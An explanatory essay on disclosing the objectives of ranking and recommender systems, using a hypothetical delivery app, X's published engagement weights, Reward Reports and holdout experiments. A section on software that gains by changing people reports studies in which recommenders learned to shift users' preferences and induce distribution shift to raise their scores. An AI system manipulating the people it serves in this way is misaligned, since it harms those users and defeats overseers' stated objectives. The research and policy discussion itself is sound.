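Trained models supply the predictions, often probabilities, such as the chance that someone will click. People at the firm choose how much weight each prediction gets. The software scores every candidate and puts the highest-scoring one first.

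Suppose a customer's usual olive oil is out of stock and the delivery app can propose one of two other brands. It uses this value model:

score = P(buy) × margin − w × P(regret)

P(buy) is the predicted chance that the customer buys the substitute, the margin is what the operator earns on it, and P(regret) is the predicted chance that the customer later regrets it. The weight w determines how much regret counts.

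| Substitute | P(buy) | Margin | P(regret) | Score when w = 1 | Score when w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | €4 | 0.20 | 1.20 − 0.20 = 1.00 | 1.20 − 1.00 = 0.20 |
| B | 0.25 | €2 | 0.05 | 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45 | 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 |

The app proposes A when w = 1 and B when w = 5. The order changes when w passes about 4.67. In both cases the operator's list of parameters would read "how likely you are to buy the product, our margin, and how likely you are to regret it", so nobody could tell from the list which product comes first.

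The weight is easy to explain here because the rest of the formula is in euros. Setting w at 5 means the operator treats regret that is certain to occur as a loss of €5. A customer can have an opinion about that and notice if the figure drops to €1.

An operator can publish the formula and the weight truthfully and still give customers a false impression. For example, some customers may request a refund only a quarter of the times they regret a purchase. If the app learns regret from refund requests, it will predict 0.05 for substitute A instead of the true 0.20, and 0.0125 for B instead of 0.05. With w = 5, A now scores 1.20 − 0.25 = 0.95 and B about 0.44, so the app offers these customers A, the product they are more likely to regret. Only testing the predictions against those customers' own answers would reveal the error.

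### What *Better Feeds* would publish

Moehring and colleagues reviewed what platforms had disclosed under Article 27 of the Digital Services Act by early 2025. The platforms listed the signals they used, but only TikTok and Snap gave any information about which counted most. Both named engagement, meaning actions such as likes and clicks. No platform published the relative weights of its predictions or the metrics it used to judge its systems and teams.

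*Better Feeds* proposes that platforms publish four things:

- **Input data:** every source of information used in ranking, including the inputs of any other model whose output feeds into it. The list would also cover data from the firm's other products, so YouTube would have to say whether it uses people's Google searches.
- **Values and weights:** everything the value model counts, with an indication of how heavily each item counts.
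- **Long-term value metrics:** how the firm measures whether the service fits what users want on reflection, as opposed to what they click on impulse. For each metric, the firm would give the method of calculation, the groups of users and the period it covers.
- **Team metrics:** the numbers by which the firm judges the teams that design the system.

Under the proposal, a platform that tailors its recommendations to particular age groups or regions would report on those groups separately. The proposal is also meant for online shops, so it could cover the delivery app. But its "input data" are mainly live inputs, so an operator could fill in the whole list without describing the records its models learned from.

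Reported weights can mislead because their size depends on the units of the predictions they multiply. A platform that measures predicted viewing time in seconds instead of minutes can divide its weight by 60 without changing the ranking, and viewing time will then appear to matter much less. Moehring and colleagues therefore propose that platforms multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its prediction, a measure of how much the prediction varies between items.

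Suppose that, across possible substitutes in the delivery app, the expected margin, P(buy) × margin, has a standard deviation of €0.40 and P(regret) has a standard deviation of 0.10. With w = 1, the adjusted weights are 0.40 for margin and 0.10 for regret. With w = 5, they are 0.40 and 0.50, so regret now has more influence than margin. The adjusted weights stay the same if the operator changes its units.

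The proposal then gives up much of this precision. Platforms would publish only the quartile of each weight (the quarter of the list it falls in) and the overall distribution. Moehring and colleagues propose this because raw weights are hard to interpret and firms might claim them as trade secrets. Adjusting the weights largely solves the first problem. Quartiles also hide large changes, since a weight near the top of a list of 20 could double and stay in the same quartile. Even a statement that regret outweighs margin would be true of the app both at w = 4.5, where A still leads by 0.30 to 0.28, and at w = 5, where B leads. Exact adjusted weights would be more useful, so the case for quartiles depends on how much secrecy an operator really needs.

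The long-term value metric has a different weakness, because each platform may decide how to measure it. The report allows platforms to use daily use over time, among other approaches. The delivery app could therefore publish "share of customers still ordering after a year", which would look good in a village simply because no other shop delivers there. Moehring and colleagues accept this freedom partly because the US Constitution's protection of free speech limits what the law can make firms say. They suggest that public authorities check the firms' figures against their own user surveys.

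Firms would publish the metrics they use to judge their teams by default. Authorities could grant exceptions, for instance when a metric would reveal an unannounced feature. The report also recommends an independent audit, because a firm could easily judge its teams by one set of metrics and publish another.

### An earlier proposal, and the trade-secret objection

The Integrity Institute's *Ranking and Design Transparency* (2021), a set of draft slides from a network of people who have worked on safety at social media companies, follows the order in which a ranking system operates. Platforms would publish:

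1. the most important features, meaning facts about the content or the user, with an estimate of how much each matters;
2. the models that contribute to positive scores, especially those that predict what users will do;
3. how they calculate the final score;
4. the main objectives of the ranking system, with their specific definitions;
5. the general process by which they decide on changes.

This goes further than *Better Feeds* in one respect, since it calls for the calculation itself. The second item is oddly narrow because it doesn't cover models that only lower a score. The delivery app's operator could therefore leave the regret model off the list of models, but would still have to include it in the calculation.

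The slides also address the trade-secret objection that rivals could copy a ranking system if its operator described it. For systems built on engagement, the Integrity Institute replies that the most important features are trivial. Everyone in the industry already knows that such a system takes into account how engaging a post is and whether the user has engaged with its author before. Operators could describe nontrivial features in more general terms. The slides say there are ways to publish the final calculation while respecting proprietary information, but they don't name any.

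That reply is convincing for lists of features and models, but less so for exact numbers, which a firm may have spent years of experiments finding. For the delivery app, w is probably not very valuable to a competitor, whose customers and products differ. The margin on each product is more sensitive, because a supplier who learned that the operator earns €4 on a bottle would demand a higher price. The operator could publish "our margin" as a term, and the €5 it charges itself for regret, without revealing its margin on any product. When a person demands an explanation under the GDPR, a claim of secrecy is not decisive, because the Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a regulator or court must weigh it.

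### Bills in American states

Legislators in 35 American states introduced more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 2023 and 2024, according to *Better Feeds*. More than a dozen became law, and opponents challenged many of those in court. Moehring and colleagues cite Minnesota's SF 2716 and the Oklahoma Social Media Transparency Act as examples of a common type of bill, which would require platforms to disclose more about how they rank content and to let users opt out, usually by switching to a chronological feed.

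Openness about ranking could mean disclosing a list of signals, a formula or a goal, and a platform will tend to choose the vaguest option the wording allows. Moehring and colleagues complain that many attempts at regulation ignore incentives inside firms, such as the link between a team's metrics and its rewards. A bill that required platforms to disclose the team metric and the value model separately would leave less room for a vague answer. An opt-out is no substitute for this disclosure, because a user who switches to a chronological feed learns nothing about what the ranked feed was optimising.

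Such a bill would also have to survive a free-speech challenge. In late 2024 a federal court let California's restrictions on algorithmic feeds for minors go ahead. The judge distinguished parts of an algorithm that convey a point of view, such as decisions about which content to allow, from functional parts, such as optimising for time spent. The case concerned restrictions on feeds rather than disclosure, but if courts applied the same distinction to disclosure, it should be easier to require a platform to state that it maximises time spent than to explain which opinions it considers harmful.

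### What X published, and what it kept back

In March 2023, Twitter (now X) became the first very large platform to publish its ranking code in such detail. It released the code for training its models but not the trained models or the data, which would have violated users' privacy. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who later joined the *Better Feeds* group, assessed the release in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. He considered the engagement formula the most important revelation. The formula was not in the code, because engineers adjust its weights so often that Twitter stored them elsewhere and had to publish them separately.

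Users could learn from the formula that clicking "not interested" would improve their feed, because it gave a heavy negative weight to the chance of that click. The formula apparently did not reward posts for making people pause while scrolling. Narayanan welcomed this, because people also pause at things they would never choose to see. The code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan warned that doubling a post's score does not mean doubling its audience, because reach depends on how users and the software react to each other over time.

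The weights were easy to misread. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* says a reply was worth 27 retweets and a retweet two likes, which would make a reply worth 54 likes. The higher figure is probably a mistake, and a reader who relied on it would overestimate the weight of replies by a factor of two.

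In September 2025 X published a large code update without the real weights. Bekavac and Mayer started from the timeline that users see and traced each decision back through about 615,000 lines of code. They found 30 weights, all set to 0.0 because X loads the actual values when the software runs. They could therefore see which kinds of engagement X predicted but not which ones it rewarded. They also found 13 points at which code in use depended on something X had not released, including the ranking models themselves. The release also contained old code that no longer ran, with 36 references to settings that X had removed, so a careless reader could have reported mechanisms that X had abandoned.

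X released a rewritten system in January 2026. It ranks posts with a transformer, the kind of neural network used in chatbots, adapted from the Grok model released by xAI, Elon Musk's company. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* quotes Musk promising a new release every four weeks with notes for developers. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* noted that the weights again appeared to be missing. In the description accompanying its May update, X (2026) gave the formula as the sum of each action's probability times its weight. It listed 15 actions, from liking a post to reporting it, but didn't give the values of the weights.

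The values came out on 13 August. Antipov (2026) listed them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, and the main ones were as follows.

| Predicted action by the viewer | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copies the link to share it | 20 |
| Replies, quotes, or sends the post in a private message | 5 each |
| Follows the author | 4 |
| Reposts | 1 |
| Likes | 0.5 |
| Opens a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Blocks the author | −31.2 |
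| Clicks "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mutes the author | −58.8 |
| Reports the post | −234 |

Some readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X explained in a correction the next day that the software multiplies each weight by the predicted chance that this particular viewer will act, not by the number of people who have acted. A report is, on average, more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a 5 percent chance of liking a post and a 0.005 percent chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts 0.00005 × 234 = 0.0117. The report therefore has less than half the effect of the like, even though its weight is 468 times larger. The adjustment in *Better Feeds* would have prevented this misunderstanding, because it accounts for how much each prediction varies.

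The published weights also let readers track changes. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) compares them with those of 2023 and finds that the weight on replies had dropped from 13.5 to 5. Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 by December. Mick also reports that the weight on a like had risen from 0.5 in August to 0.708, so the penalty measured in likes had fallen from about 86 to 79. Multiplying every weight by ten would leave the order of the posts unchanged, so a single weight is meaningful only if readers can compare it with the others.

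The formula does not fully describe how X ranks posts or why. Antipov explains that, after scoring, X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75, lowers repeated posts by the same author, promotes some posts by little-known authors and rearranges the results for variety. Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, quotes X's vice president of product, Keith Coleman, as saying that people get the central ranking code. Neither Antipov nor Pensler mentions any metric by which X judges the team that chooses the weights. A reader can see that copying a link counts 40 times as much as a like, but not whether X chose that number to please users, attract new ones or sell more advertising.

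### Neural networks and written instructions

After the January release, Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, argued that X's biases were now in the trained model rather than the source code. In his account, the model had learned to treat posts with many reactions as interesting, and populist and right-wing posts get a disproportionate share of reactions because they provoke outrage. The feed could therefore acquire a political preference that nobody wrote into the code. If he is right, outsiders can learn little from published weights about which posts the feed will favour.

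Wiedemann was giving an expert opinion, not reporting a measurement, but the mechanism is plausible, and it is the same one behind the delivery app's error about regret. The weights are still meaningful because the neural network predicts what users will do, while people at X decide how much each action is worth. Machine Learning At Scale, a newsletter for engineers, had assumed that the hand-tuned sum was gone, then found it in the May code with 22 weighted actions. An outsider who knows that X rewards replies, and that outrage attracts replies, can predict the result Wiedemann describes.

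The objection is stronger when a single network produces the score and there is no sum to publish. Moehring and colleagues answer that people still choose numbers at an earlier stage. To train such a network, the operator first assigns values to past examples, and it could disclose how it does this. The delivery app's operator might label every past substitution with the margin it earned, minus €5 if the customer regretted it. The labels then include the weight from the value model. If the software learns by trial and error instead, the operator could publish its rule for calculating the reward.

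Written instructions are harder to disclose usefully. Some systems give a language model written instructions for judging items before or during ranking. X's 2025 code could attach 13 judgements by the language model Grok to each post, including whether it was spam, low quality or "slop". The release included neither Grok's instructions nor definitions of these labels. Bekavac and Mayer warn against trusting the names of labels. For example, Meta's AI agent Muse receives the label "safety blocklist" for blocked web addresses, although the list includes the sites of the BBC and The New York Times.

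Suppose the delivery app asks a language model to "choose a sensible replacement, and prefer our own brand when the quality is similar". The operator should publish that sentence, because it is the system's nearest equivalent to a weight. But nobody can calculate from it how often the model will choose the operator's own brand, or what it will treat as "similar". Bekavac and Mayer recommend disclosing the instructions together with the model's training objectives and its measured performance on each kind of judgement. Even these disclosures wouldn't let an auditor reproduce every decision, because the same model may give a different answer when it judges the same case again. For systems of this kind, test results have to provide much of the information that weights provide in other systems. A statement such as "In 1,000 trials with products of equal rating, the software chose our own brand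 820 times" would be more informative than the instruction.

### Gaming by sellers and creators

People whose income depends on a ranking will try to exploit anything they learn about it. If grocers on the delivery marketplace knew that the penalty for predicted regret is five times its probability, some would improve their products, as the operator wanted, while others might offer customers a voucher for not requesting a refund. The vouchers would work only because the app measures regret through refunds, so the measurement is partly at fault.

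People game systems even when the objective is secret. Moehring and colleagues note that creators already ask followers to like their posts because they believe it helps, and retailers run contests that reward customers for resharing. Secrecy favours those who can afford to experiment or who know someone at the company. Publishing the objective gives small sellers the same information.

Narayanan argues that the risk of gaming is no reason in principle to oppose transparency, because platforms can detect gaming and make their systems more resistant to it, though this is harder for a company that has dismissed many of its engineers. X has since tried both. Antipov reports that a "not interested" click or a complaint influences ranking only if the post reached the person through the home feed, so a group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should have less effect. Mick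 describes labels for posts that push people to reply, with a note from X that predicted replies to such posts do not count. One switch was missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that the rule was active. These measures do not establish whether gaming on X has increased or decreased since August.

The objection that disclosure enables gaming is strongest for rules that catch fraud and abuse. A spammer who knows the exact threshold at which a filter acts can stay just below it, and honest users gain little from knowing the number. For this reason, Bekavac and Mayer expect any large platform to keep some moderation rules and safety thresholds confidential. This reasoning does not extend to the weight a system gives a purchase or a like. An operator that cites gaming as a reason to withhold information should have to say which rule someone could evade and how.

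### Different details for different readers

Trade secrets and gaming are reasons to withhold some details from the public, but not from everyone. *Better Feeds* already has elements of a tiered scheme, with publication as the default, exceptions that an authority approves, and an independent auditor. Bekavac and Mayer cite the legal scholar Paddy Leerssen, who divides European transparency rules into user notices, government audits, and data-sharing partnerships. Leerssen also argues for public access to data.

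For the delivery app, the public statement could be short:

> When a product is out of stock, we suggest the substitute with the highest score. The score is the profit we expect to make, minus €5 times the chance that you will regret the purchase. We estimate regret from refund requests, so we may underestimate it for customers who rarely ask for refunds. We judge the responsible team by profit per order and the share of orders with a refund request.

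The statement gives the formula, the weight, the known weakness of a prediction and the team metrics in under a hundred words. It leaves out the profit on each product and the rules for detecting false refund claims. The table lists suggested recipients for the rest.

| Meaning of "objective" | Public | Regulator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business goal | One plain sentence | Internal plans, on request | Plans and board papers, to compare with the sentence |
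| Team metrics | Each metric and how the firm calculates it | Targets, and any metric withheld to protect an unannounced feature | Records of how the firm actually judged the team |
| Formula or reward | Every term and its weight, or the rules for labels and rewards | Weights for each customer group, margins and fraud rules | The settings in use |
| What the system in fact pursues | A summary of test results, including failures | Full results for each customer group | Access to run new tests |

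A drawback of tiers is that the public has to trust that the operator withheld only what it needed to. Bekavac and Mayer listed the parts missing from X's release, with the question each would answer, but they point out that outsiders could not judge from the release whether trade secrecy or security justified any given omission. Operators could be required to publish such a list themselves. The delivery app's might read, "We have given the regulator, but not the public, our margin on each product and our rules for spotting false refund claims." A customer or journalist who thinks one of those items should be public would then know what to ask for.

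## How to keep the statement accurate while the system learns

A disclosure describes an adaptive environment as it was when the operator wrote it. It goes out of date when the operator changes something, as X did when it cut the weight on replies. It can also go out of date even if nobody at the firm changes the software, because the system retrains on users' choices that its earlier screens shaped.

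### The slot that disappears

Suppose the delivery app drops any slot chosen by fewer than 5 percent of the customers offered it. A cheap evening slot is third in the list, where 6 percent choose it, so the app keeps it. The operator then reorders the list to fill half-empty vans, and the evening slot moves to fifth place. Fewer people look that far down, so only 4 percent choose it and the app drops it.

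Customers want the slot as much as they did before. Out of every 1,000 who see it, 60 choose it when it is listed third and 40 when it is listed fifth. The cut-off is 50, so the app hides the slot only because of its position. The slot then stays hidden permanently, because the app never collects the data that could bring it back. As with the villages that saw only late slots, the retrained software may then reflect a preference that customers do not have.

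"We drop unpopular slots" remains true as the system learns, and an employee could confirm it from the logs, but it misleads readers. They will take "unpopular" to describe customers' preferences, when it partly reflects a slot's position in the list. A more accurate statement would be: "We drop a slot when fewer than 5 percent of the customers who see it choose it. Slots lower in the list get fewer orders, and we decide the order of the list. We do not retest slots that we have dropped." The operator could omit the last sentence if it showed dropped slots in third place to a small random group of customers each month and restored any that at least 5 percent of them chose.

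### Software that gains by changing people

The evening slot disappears only because the rule is crude, and the app gains nothing from losing it. But training can also reward software for changing the people it serves. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when this happens in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. A news recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by predicting better, or by changing its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict.

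In one of Krueger and colleagues' tests, a program guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for one number, the other becomes easier to predict at the next step. Programs given ordinary training, which corrects each error as it occurs, almost never learned to exploit this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often sacrificed accuracy now for an easier task later. In a second test, a game in which each program played against its own previous move, one simple learning method failed in three of five runs even without population-based training, although it was set to value only the immediate reward.

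They also built a toy news service. Showing a simulated reader an article increased that type of reader's interest in the topic, and readers who disliked the top article came back less often. Over 20 paired runs, population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy sooner, but it also sped up changes in readers' interests and in the mix of readers. This extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate. A proposed remedy moves copies of the recommender between parallel environments so that none benefits from changes it caused. It worked well in the simple tests but not in the news service.

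Krueger and colleagues built the shift into their simulation, so their results don't show how common it is in real products. They do show a gap in disclosures, because the measure of success was the same with and without population-based training. An operator could have published "we maximise the accuracy of our click predictions" and then changed the training method without needing to revise the statement.

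How far ahead the software optimises also matters. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever they expected to be shown. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them more profitable to serve. One recommender maximised immediate engagement. Another used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to increase a reward, to maximise engagement over a longer period. A third did the same but was penalised for shifting users' tastes. The table gives three scores for the items that users chose.

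| Engagement, judged by | Immediate | Long-run | Long-run with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The tastes they would have developed from random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

On the usual measure, in the first row, the long-run recommender scores 31 percent higher than the immediate one. Judged by users' initial tastes, its recommendations were worth about nothing. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement from the penalty as slight, but a firm might disagree, since the loss is about 30 percent of the long-run recommender's engagement.

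Carroll and colleagues also tested whether an operator could foresee such shifts from its ordinary logs. A model that learned from 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose could estimate their tastes almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules of the simulation. It correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, although it overrated the unpenalised one. An operator could therefore publish a forecast before it releases a new version. The forecast would be less reliable with real people, because the method has to assume how tastes lead to choices. Carroll and colleagues also deliberately chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and they wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

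The delivery app might be trained on tonight's profit or on the profit from a customer over the next year. In the second case, training could reward the software for getting people used to late slots. "We maximise profit" describes both, so the statement should also give the period and the training method.

### Reward Reports

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a document that the operator revises for as long as the system runs. Although the name comes from reinforcement learning, they intend the format for any system that a firm repeatedly retrains. Earlier formats, such as datasheets and model cards, describe a fixed dataset or trained model. A Reward Report sets out what a system does with its predictions (action), for what purpose (objective), and how data from its own operation change it (adaptation).

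Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback. Control feedback is the system's response to the current situation under fixed rules, such as the delivery app offering a slot because a van has space tonight. Behaviour feedback changes the rules themselves, for example when the operator retrains the system on last month's orders. Exogenous feedback is how the surrounding world reacts, such as a village shop closing because the app has taken its customers. The operator usually has no data on exogenous feedback, which is a reason to keep revising the document.

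A Reward Report has six sections.

| Section | What the operator records | Example for the delivery app |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs it, the dates when this reward applies, and a contact | The reward in use since 1 March |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the reason for using a learning system, the metrics inside the reward, those the firm only watches, and known failures | Profit per order is in the reward; villages without an evening slot are only watched |
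| Institutional interface | Who is affected, whose job the system takes over, and how people can get an explanation or object | Customers, couriers and grocers |
| Implementation | How the firm built the reward, what the system observes and does, possible bias in the measurements, and how often it retrains | Retraining every week on orders from screens the app arranged |
| Evaluation | Tests before release, and how well they predict live behaviour | A simulation of slot choices, compared with actual orders |
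| System maintenance | How often the firm revises the report, which events force an early revision, and a log of changes | Every quarter, or when a watched metric moves too far |

The most instructive of their four cases is partly fiction. Project Flow is a real research tool for simulating traffic with self-driving cars. Gilbert and colleagues imagine California's transport department, Caltrans, using it near a freeway exit in Oakland, where the software advises connected cars on their speed to prevent stop-and-go traffic. The reward is

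r = 25 − |25 − v| − 0.1 × (sum of each guided car's shortfall from a one-second gap)

where v is the overall speed of the traffic in metres per second. At 20 metres per second, with one guided car following 0.6 seconds behind the vehicle in front, the reward is 25 − 5 − 0.04 = 19.96.

In the story, the system goes live in January 2021, and Caltrans agrees with two cities to review and retrain it every six weeks. In February it performs worse than the simulation predicted, so the engineers lengthen the simulated road from 500 to 800 metres. By April officials notice that the software holds back diesel vehicles. They start tracking diesel traffic but don't change the reward. In May the figures show far fewer diesels using the exit, but nobody acts. In June nearby residents complain about diesels driving through their streets, and officials use the log to work out why.

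The formula does not include diesels or side streets, and the log records no change to it across six versions. Publishing the objective once would have been accurate throughout, but it would not have alerted anyone to the problem. The log helped officials find the cause, but they already had the figures in May, so a good record does not ensure that anyone responds to it. Keeping the record consistent is also hard. One part of the example dates the first mention of the diesel problem to version 0.3, but the log dates it to version 0.4.

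MovieLens, a film-recommendation site that the University of Minnesota has run since 1997, is a real example of a log that left out a change. By the time of the report, the site ranked films by 0.9 times the rank of their predicted rating plus 0.1 times the rank of their recent popularity, with both ranks running from 0 to 1. A film with the highest predicted rating but no recent ratings would score 0.9, while the most popular film would score 0.955 if its predicted rating ranked at 0.95. Popularity did not count before version 4.0, released in November 2014. The log entry for that version lists a new interface, a choice of models and a new source of film posters, but the change to the ranking formula appears only in other sections of the report. This omission is serious because Gilbert and colleagues consider the log the key difference between their format and others.

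The MovieLens report describes feedback more openly. People rate only films that the site has displayed and they have watched, and the site influences both. The site records when someone rates a film but not when they watched it, which makes the effects of its recommendations harder to detect.

The designers of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022, helped with the report on it. Meta planned to retrain the bot on users' reactions, but users gave a thumbs-up to only about 4 percent of messages, so the feedback may have come mainly from unusual replies. Meta had not disclosed how often it would retrain the bot or specified what would prompt a new report. Completing the template revealed these gaps but could not fill them. The fourth case, DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero, needs such a report least, because the rules of chess do not change in response to a player.

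Public evidence suggests that Reward Reports are better known than used. In January 2026 the Reward Reports project page offered a template and advertised for interns but named no company that had adopted the format. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* teaches Reward Reports, though one of the format's inventors worked at Hugging Face. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) lists the format among the established ways to document AI and says nothing equivalent existed for AI agents. The need remains, since *RAD-AI* (2026) says standard software architecture documents cannot capture "data-dependent evolution".

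One likely obstacle is the effort of revisiting the template's 26 entries at each revision. Winecoff and Bogen (2024) examined 37 proposed documentation formats and 22 studies of how people use them in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, and found that practical difficulties often prevent the hoped-for benefits. If a law required the whole template, operators would probably submit many entries like MuZero's "Not documented". For a delivery app, the objective, the watched metrics, the retraining schedule and the log would cover most of what changes.

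### Holdout experiments

A log records what the operator did, but not whether customers are better off for it. To find that out, Moehring and colleagues propose that platforms continuously run holdout experiments, which keep some users on the old design while everyone else gets the new ones. Each would last at least 12 months, with a new group starting every year. The holdout group would receive only changes meant to prevent direct and immediate harm without raising engagement or revenue, such as a measure against suicidal content.

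The length of a test matters because people may dislike a change at first but like it after a year, or the reverse. Platforms run thousands of tests each year, many lasting only days or weeks, and a team that sees usage fall in the first month has little reason to wait. But longer tests are feasible. Meta has kept a group of users without advertisements for years, Twitter did the same with a group that had no personalised feeds, and both shared results.

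The platform would compare the two groups on at least three things:

- how many people still use the service daily after, for example, 1, 6 and 12 months;
- what they report about their experiences in surveys or interviews;
- measures of harm or benefit, such as well-being or conflict, which the platform defines.

The platform would publish the combined results and the size of the holdout group, but would not have to reveal which features it had changed. The group should match the user base in age, region and level of use, as far as the platform has those data, but include extra people at particular risk, such as minors and the heaviest users.

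Moehring and colleagues want groups large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point, which is much harder for a small firm. Suppose 60 percent of the delivery app's customers still order after a year. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, an app with a million customers needs a holdout group of about 19,000, or 2 percent. An app with 100,000 customers needs about 25,000, a quarter of its customers. With 50,000 customers, even a holdout group of half of them is not enough. The operator also has to maintain two versions of its software, and the holdout customers miss a year of improvements. A law could reasonably exempt small operators or let them look for larger effects.

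Operators could also cheat by neglecting the old version until the new one looks good beside it, so the proposal includes a yearly outside audit. Even an honest experiment measures only the combined effect of a year's changes, so operators cannot tell which change drove people away. In the delivery app, both groups also compete for the same vans. If the new design sends more people to Saturday morning, holdout customers will find it full, and their experience will no longer reflect the old design.

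The most important limit here is that the comparison can miss losses caused by feedback loops. To keep the comparison fair, the operator must keep retraining the old version's models. If the app dropped the evening slot before the experiment began, neither group sees it, so comparing them can't show the effect of dropping it. Withholding personalisation altogether, as Twitter did, would be more likely to expose this kind of loss, provided that the comparison group got the full list of slots. Retesting dropped slots on random customers is cheaper and tests for the loss more directly.

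### When a change should trigger a new statement

An operator that retrains its system every week cannot sensibly rewrite its public statement each time, and few customers would read the updates. The law therefore has to specify which events require a new statement. Several of the options below come from the Project Flow and MovieLens reports.

| Trigger | What speaks for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
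| A fixed interval, such as every quarter | Anyone can see whether the operator missed the date | Harm can build up between dates, and many updates will contain nothing new |
| A major release | Engineers already write notes for each one | The operator decides what is "major", and retraining may not count |
| A change to the objective, its weights, the training method or the period it looks ahead | It covers the deliberate decisions that most affect the software's aim | It misses drift that nobody decided on |
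| A watched metric passes a set threshold | It catches drift, including the lost evening slot | It works only for effects that someone thought to measure |
| A set number of complaints, or a demand from an affected group | It can reveal effects that nobody measured, like the diesels in side streets | People rarely complain about options they never saw |
| Tests or outside observers contradict the statement | It targets accuracy directly | Someone needs the access and money to test |

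No single trigger for updating the statement is enough. A deliberate change to the objective or training method should require a new statement before it takes effect, because the operator knows about it in advance. The EU's Platform Work Directive already takes this approach for changes that affect couriers' working conditions. Drift should require a new statement once it passes a threshold, such as a fall of 10 percentage points in the share of villages with an evening slot since the last statement. The operator should publish the threshold in advance, because otherwise it could choose one that its own figures never reach. A yearly review would catch some of the changes these triggers miss, and complaints or failed tests should prompt an earlier review.

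Smaller changes can go into a public log, which software could largely fill in automatically. Every entry should state whether the objective changed, even if the answer is no, since a required field would have made the omission in the MovieLens log harder to miss. If the delivery app serves 100 villages, of which 40 had an evening slot in March, its log might read:

> On 2 March, we moved the evening slot from third to fifth place to fill half-empty vans. On 16 March, our 5 percent rule removed the evening slot in 14 villages. On 17 March, we published a new statement because the share of villages with an evening slot had fallen from 40 to 26 percent, which is past our threshold. Each month we will now show removed slots in third place to a random 2 percent of customers, and restore any slot that at least 5 percent of them choose. Our objective stayed the same throughout.

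## How to describe the training data and personal data

The delivery app's log shows when the operator removed a slot, but not which records the software learned from or what it predicts about a particular customer. A useful description has to separate the records by their source and by what the software does with them, because "We train on customer data" would be true of almost any adaptive environment.

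### Five kinds of data

Whether a record is training data or a live input depends on how the operator uses it, so many records are both.

| Kind of data | Example in the delivery app | Training data or live input? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour logs | Which slots a customer saw and which one they picked | Both: live inputs tonight, training data later |
| Purchased data | A data broker's estimate of average income in each postcode | Both, if the operator adds it to past orders and also looks it up at checkout |
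| Inferred traits | A score for how much this customer cares about price | Live input; also training data if later versions learn from the scores |
| Results of experiments on users | What villagers chose when the app offered some of them a morning slot at random | Training data |
| Corpus of a general-purpose model | The web pages and books behind the chatbot that answers complaints | Training data, which another firm collected |

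If an app uses a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, the app's operator probably cannot describe the model's training data. But the operator can name the model and link to whatever its developer has published.

Inferred traits are easy to leave out of a disclosure because no customer typed them in and no broker supplied them. They can also be self-reinforcing. If the app scores someone as indifferent to price, it offers them fewer discounts. That person then uses fewer discounts, and the next round of training reinforces the score.

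Experiment results need their own entry because they can show demand that ordinary logs miss. Suppose 6 percent of the app's customers live in villages, and they placed 6 percent of the orders it learned from (120,000 of 2 million). Villagers are well represented by that measure, but the app offered them a morning slot in only 2,400 of those orders, as an experiment. They took it 600 times. Software that didn't account for which slots were offered would learn that 0.5 percent of village orders go to morning slots (600 of 120,000), even though villagers chose a morning slot 25 percent of the time when they had the option. A data statement for an adaptive environment therefore has to describe both the people in the data and the options they had.

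### Which disclosure serves which aim

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that laws on training data rest on three fallacies, each involving a gap. The specification gap is the distance between a law's aim and the disclosures it requires. The enforcement gap arises when nobody makes firms publish what the law requires, or checks whether what they publish is true. The impact gap arises when firms publish accurate information but nothing changes.

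To show the specification gap, they sort disclosures into two levels. Level 1 gives outsiders a description of the data, and level 2 gives them access:

- 1a, dataset information: the sources, the size, any cleaning, and whether the data include personal or copyrighted material;
- 1b, supply-chain information: how and from whom the developer got the data, with what consent or licence, and who labelled them for what pay;
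- 2a, membership access: a yes or no answer to whether a particular item is in the data;
- 2b, subset access: part of the data, or a sample;
- 2c, full access.

Each aim then has a minimum level.

| What someone wants to do | Minimum level |
|---|---|
| Choose a product that does not use personal data | 1a |
| Judge whether predictions are reliable for someone like them | 1a and 1b |
| Check that a developer licensed its data | 1b |
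| Check that the people who labelled the data got fair pay | 1b |
| Find out whether a model learned from their own name or likeness | 2a |
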